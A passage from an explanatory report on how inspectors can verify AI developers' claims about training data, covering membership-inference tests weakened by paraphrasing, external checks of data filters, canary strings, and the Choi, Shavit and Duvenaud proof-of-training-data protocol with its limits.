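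Researchers fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on texts from five sources, either in their original form or rewritten by other language models. They selected rewrites that kept the meaning but shared few words with the original, then ran membership tests using the original texts. A blind classifier, which has no access to the model, separated members from non-members no better than chance, so differences between the two sets of texts did not confound the comparison.

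The strongest test compared the model's loss with a reference model's. Its AUC was 0.84 to 0.92 after training on the originals and 0.67 to 0.75 after training on the paraphrases. At a false positive rate of 1%, its power fell from 12–20% to 3–8%. These results are for LoRA, which trains only a small number of added weights. When Ertan and colleagues trained all the weights, the tests still had AUCs of 0.7 to 0.8 on paraphrased data.

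Paraphrasing therefore makes training harder to detect, but the experiment gives no reason to think that it leads to more false accusations. A positive result could still be useful, but a negative one would be weak evidence of innocence if the developer had a motive to hide its training data. Paraphrasing may also change the legal claim. Copyright protects an author's expression and not the underlying facts, so a judge might treat training on a loose paraphrase differently from training on the book.

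### Checking a filter from outside

A developer may claim that it removed a class of dangerous documents from its training data. An inspector could ask the model questions about the subject, but this tests what the model knows, not whether it was trained on those documents. It may have learned the correct answers from ordinary textbooks. If it answers poorly, the documents may still have been in the training data, because later training can make a model refuse or withhold correct answers.

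She could instead measure the model's loss on the documents themselves. But public reviews and articles may share passages with them, which can lower the loss even if the filter caught every original. The test may also have little power if only a few documents got through. Suppose 20 did and she knows exactly which ones to test. If the signal is as weak as it was for a single exposure in the OLMo 2 experiment, a test at the 5% level has a power of about 7%, so a negative result is almost as likely if the filter failed as if it worked.

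She also cannot share the texts freely. Sending them to a model through a vendor's interface gives the vendor a copy, and publishing them so that others can repeat the test would spread the material the filter was meant to remove. A trusted institution could hold the texts, run the test on the developer's own computers and publish only the method and results. It could publish a cryptographic hash of the collection beforehand, so that nobody could later replace the texts unnoticed.

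If the owner of a sensitive dataset has added a canary (a random string) to every file, the inspector needs only the strings to run the test, not the texts. But a developer who knows the canary can delete every file that contains it. Any copies of the dangerous text from which someone had already removed the string would stay in the training data, and the test would not detect them.

### Checking a filter with the developer's help

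A developer who wants to prove its claim can let an inspector examine the training data, but reading a random sample would not be enough. An inspector who reads a million randomly chosen documents and finds none that are dangerous can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in a million are. A collection of 3.2 billion documents, the size of the one OLMoTrace searches, could still contain up to about 9,600 dangerous ones. A targeted search is more effective, but a search for exact strings will miss most reworded copies, as it does with benchmark questions.

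The auditor also has to know that the developer trained the model on the data she searches. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way to check this, in which the developer gives a verifier the training data, the code and the checkpoints saved during training.

1. Before training, the developer computes a random seed from a hash of the whole dataset. The seed determines the model's initial weights and the order of the data. Changing a single character would produce a completely different order, so the developer can't easily find another dataset afterwards that fits the same checkpoints.
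2. For each stretch of training between two checkpoints, the verifier samples 1% of the texts. She measures how much the model's loss on them fell during that stretch, compared with its loss on held-out texts. Models fit recent data especially closely, so the fall should be largest in the stretch that used those texts.
3. She looks for unusually large changes in the weights, retrains suspicious stretches and checks whether she gets nearly the same weights.

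The first two steps cost about 1.3% as much computation as the original training run.

The second step also gives an upper bound on how much of the claimed data the developer could have left out. Suppose the loss improved by less than some threshold on 10% of the held-out texts. Texts that the developer secretly skipped should behave like held-out texts, so about 10% of them should also fall below the threshold. If only 2% of all the claimed training texts do, then at most about 0.02/0.10, or 20%, of the claimed texts can be missing from the training run.

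For a filtering claim, the greater worry is that the developer also trained on undisclosed documents. The second step cannot detect these, because the verifier doesn't have them to test. Choi and colleagues simulated such additions with a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model. When they added computer code amounting to 5% of the data in one of 18 stretches, the weights changed by a suspicious amount, and retraining confirmed the discrepancy.

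They acknowledge that a modest addition of data to a few stretches of training would escape detection, so their method can't yet detect copyright violations. A handful of hazardous documents would be even harder to find. The method can give an inspector confidence in the bulk of the disclosed data, and she can then search that data for documents the filter missed by accident, but it doesn't protect against a developer who deliberately hides a few. The developer must also set up the seed before training begins, and the method doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the data are not known in advance.
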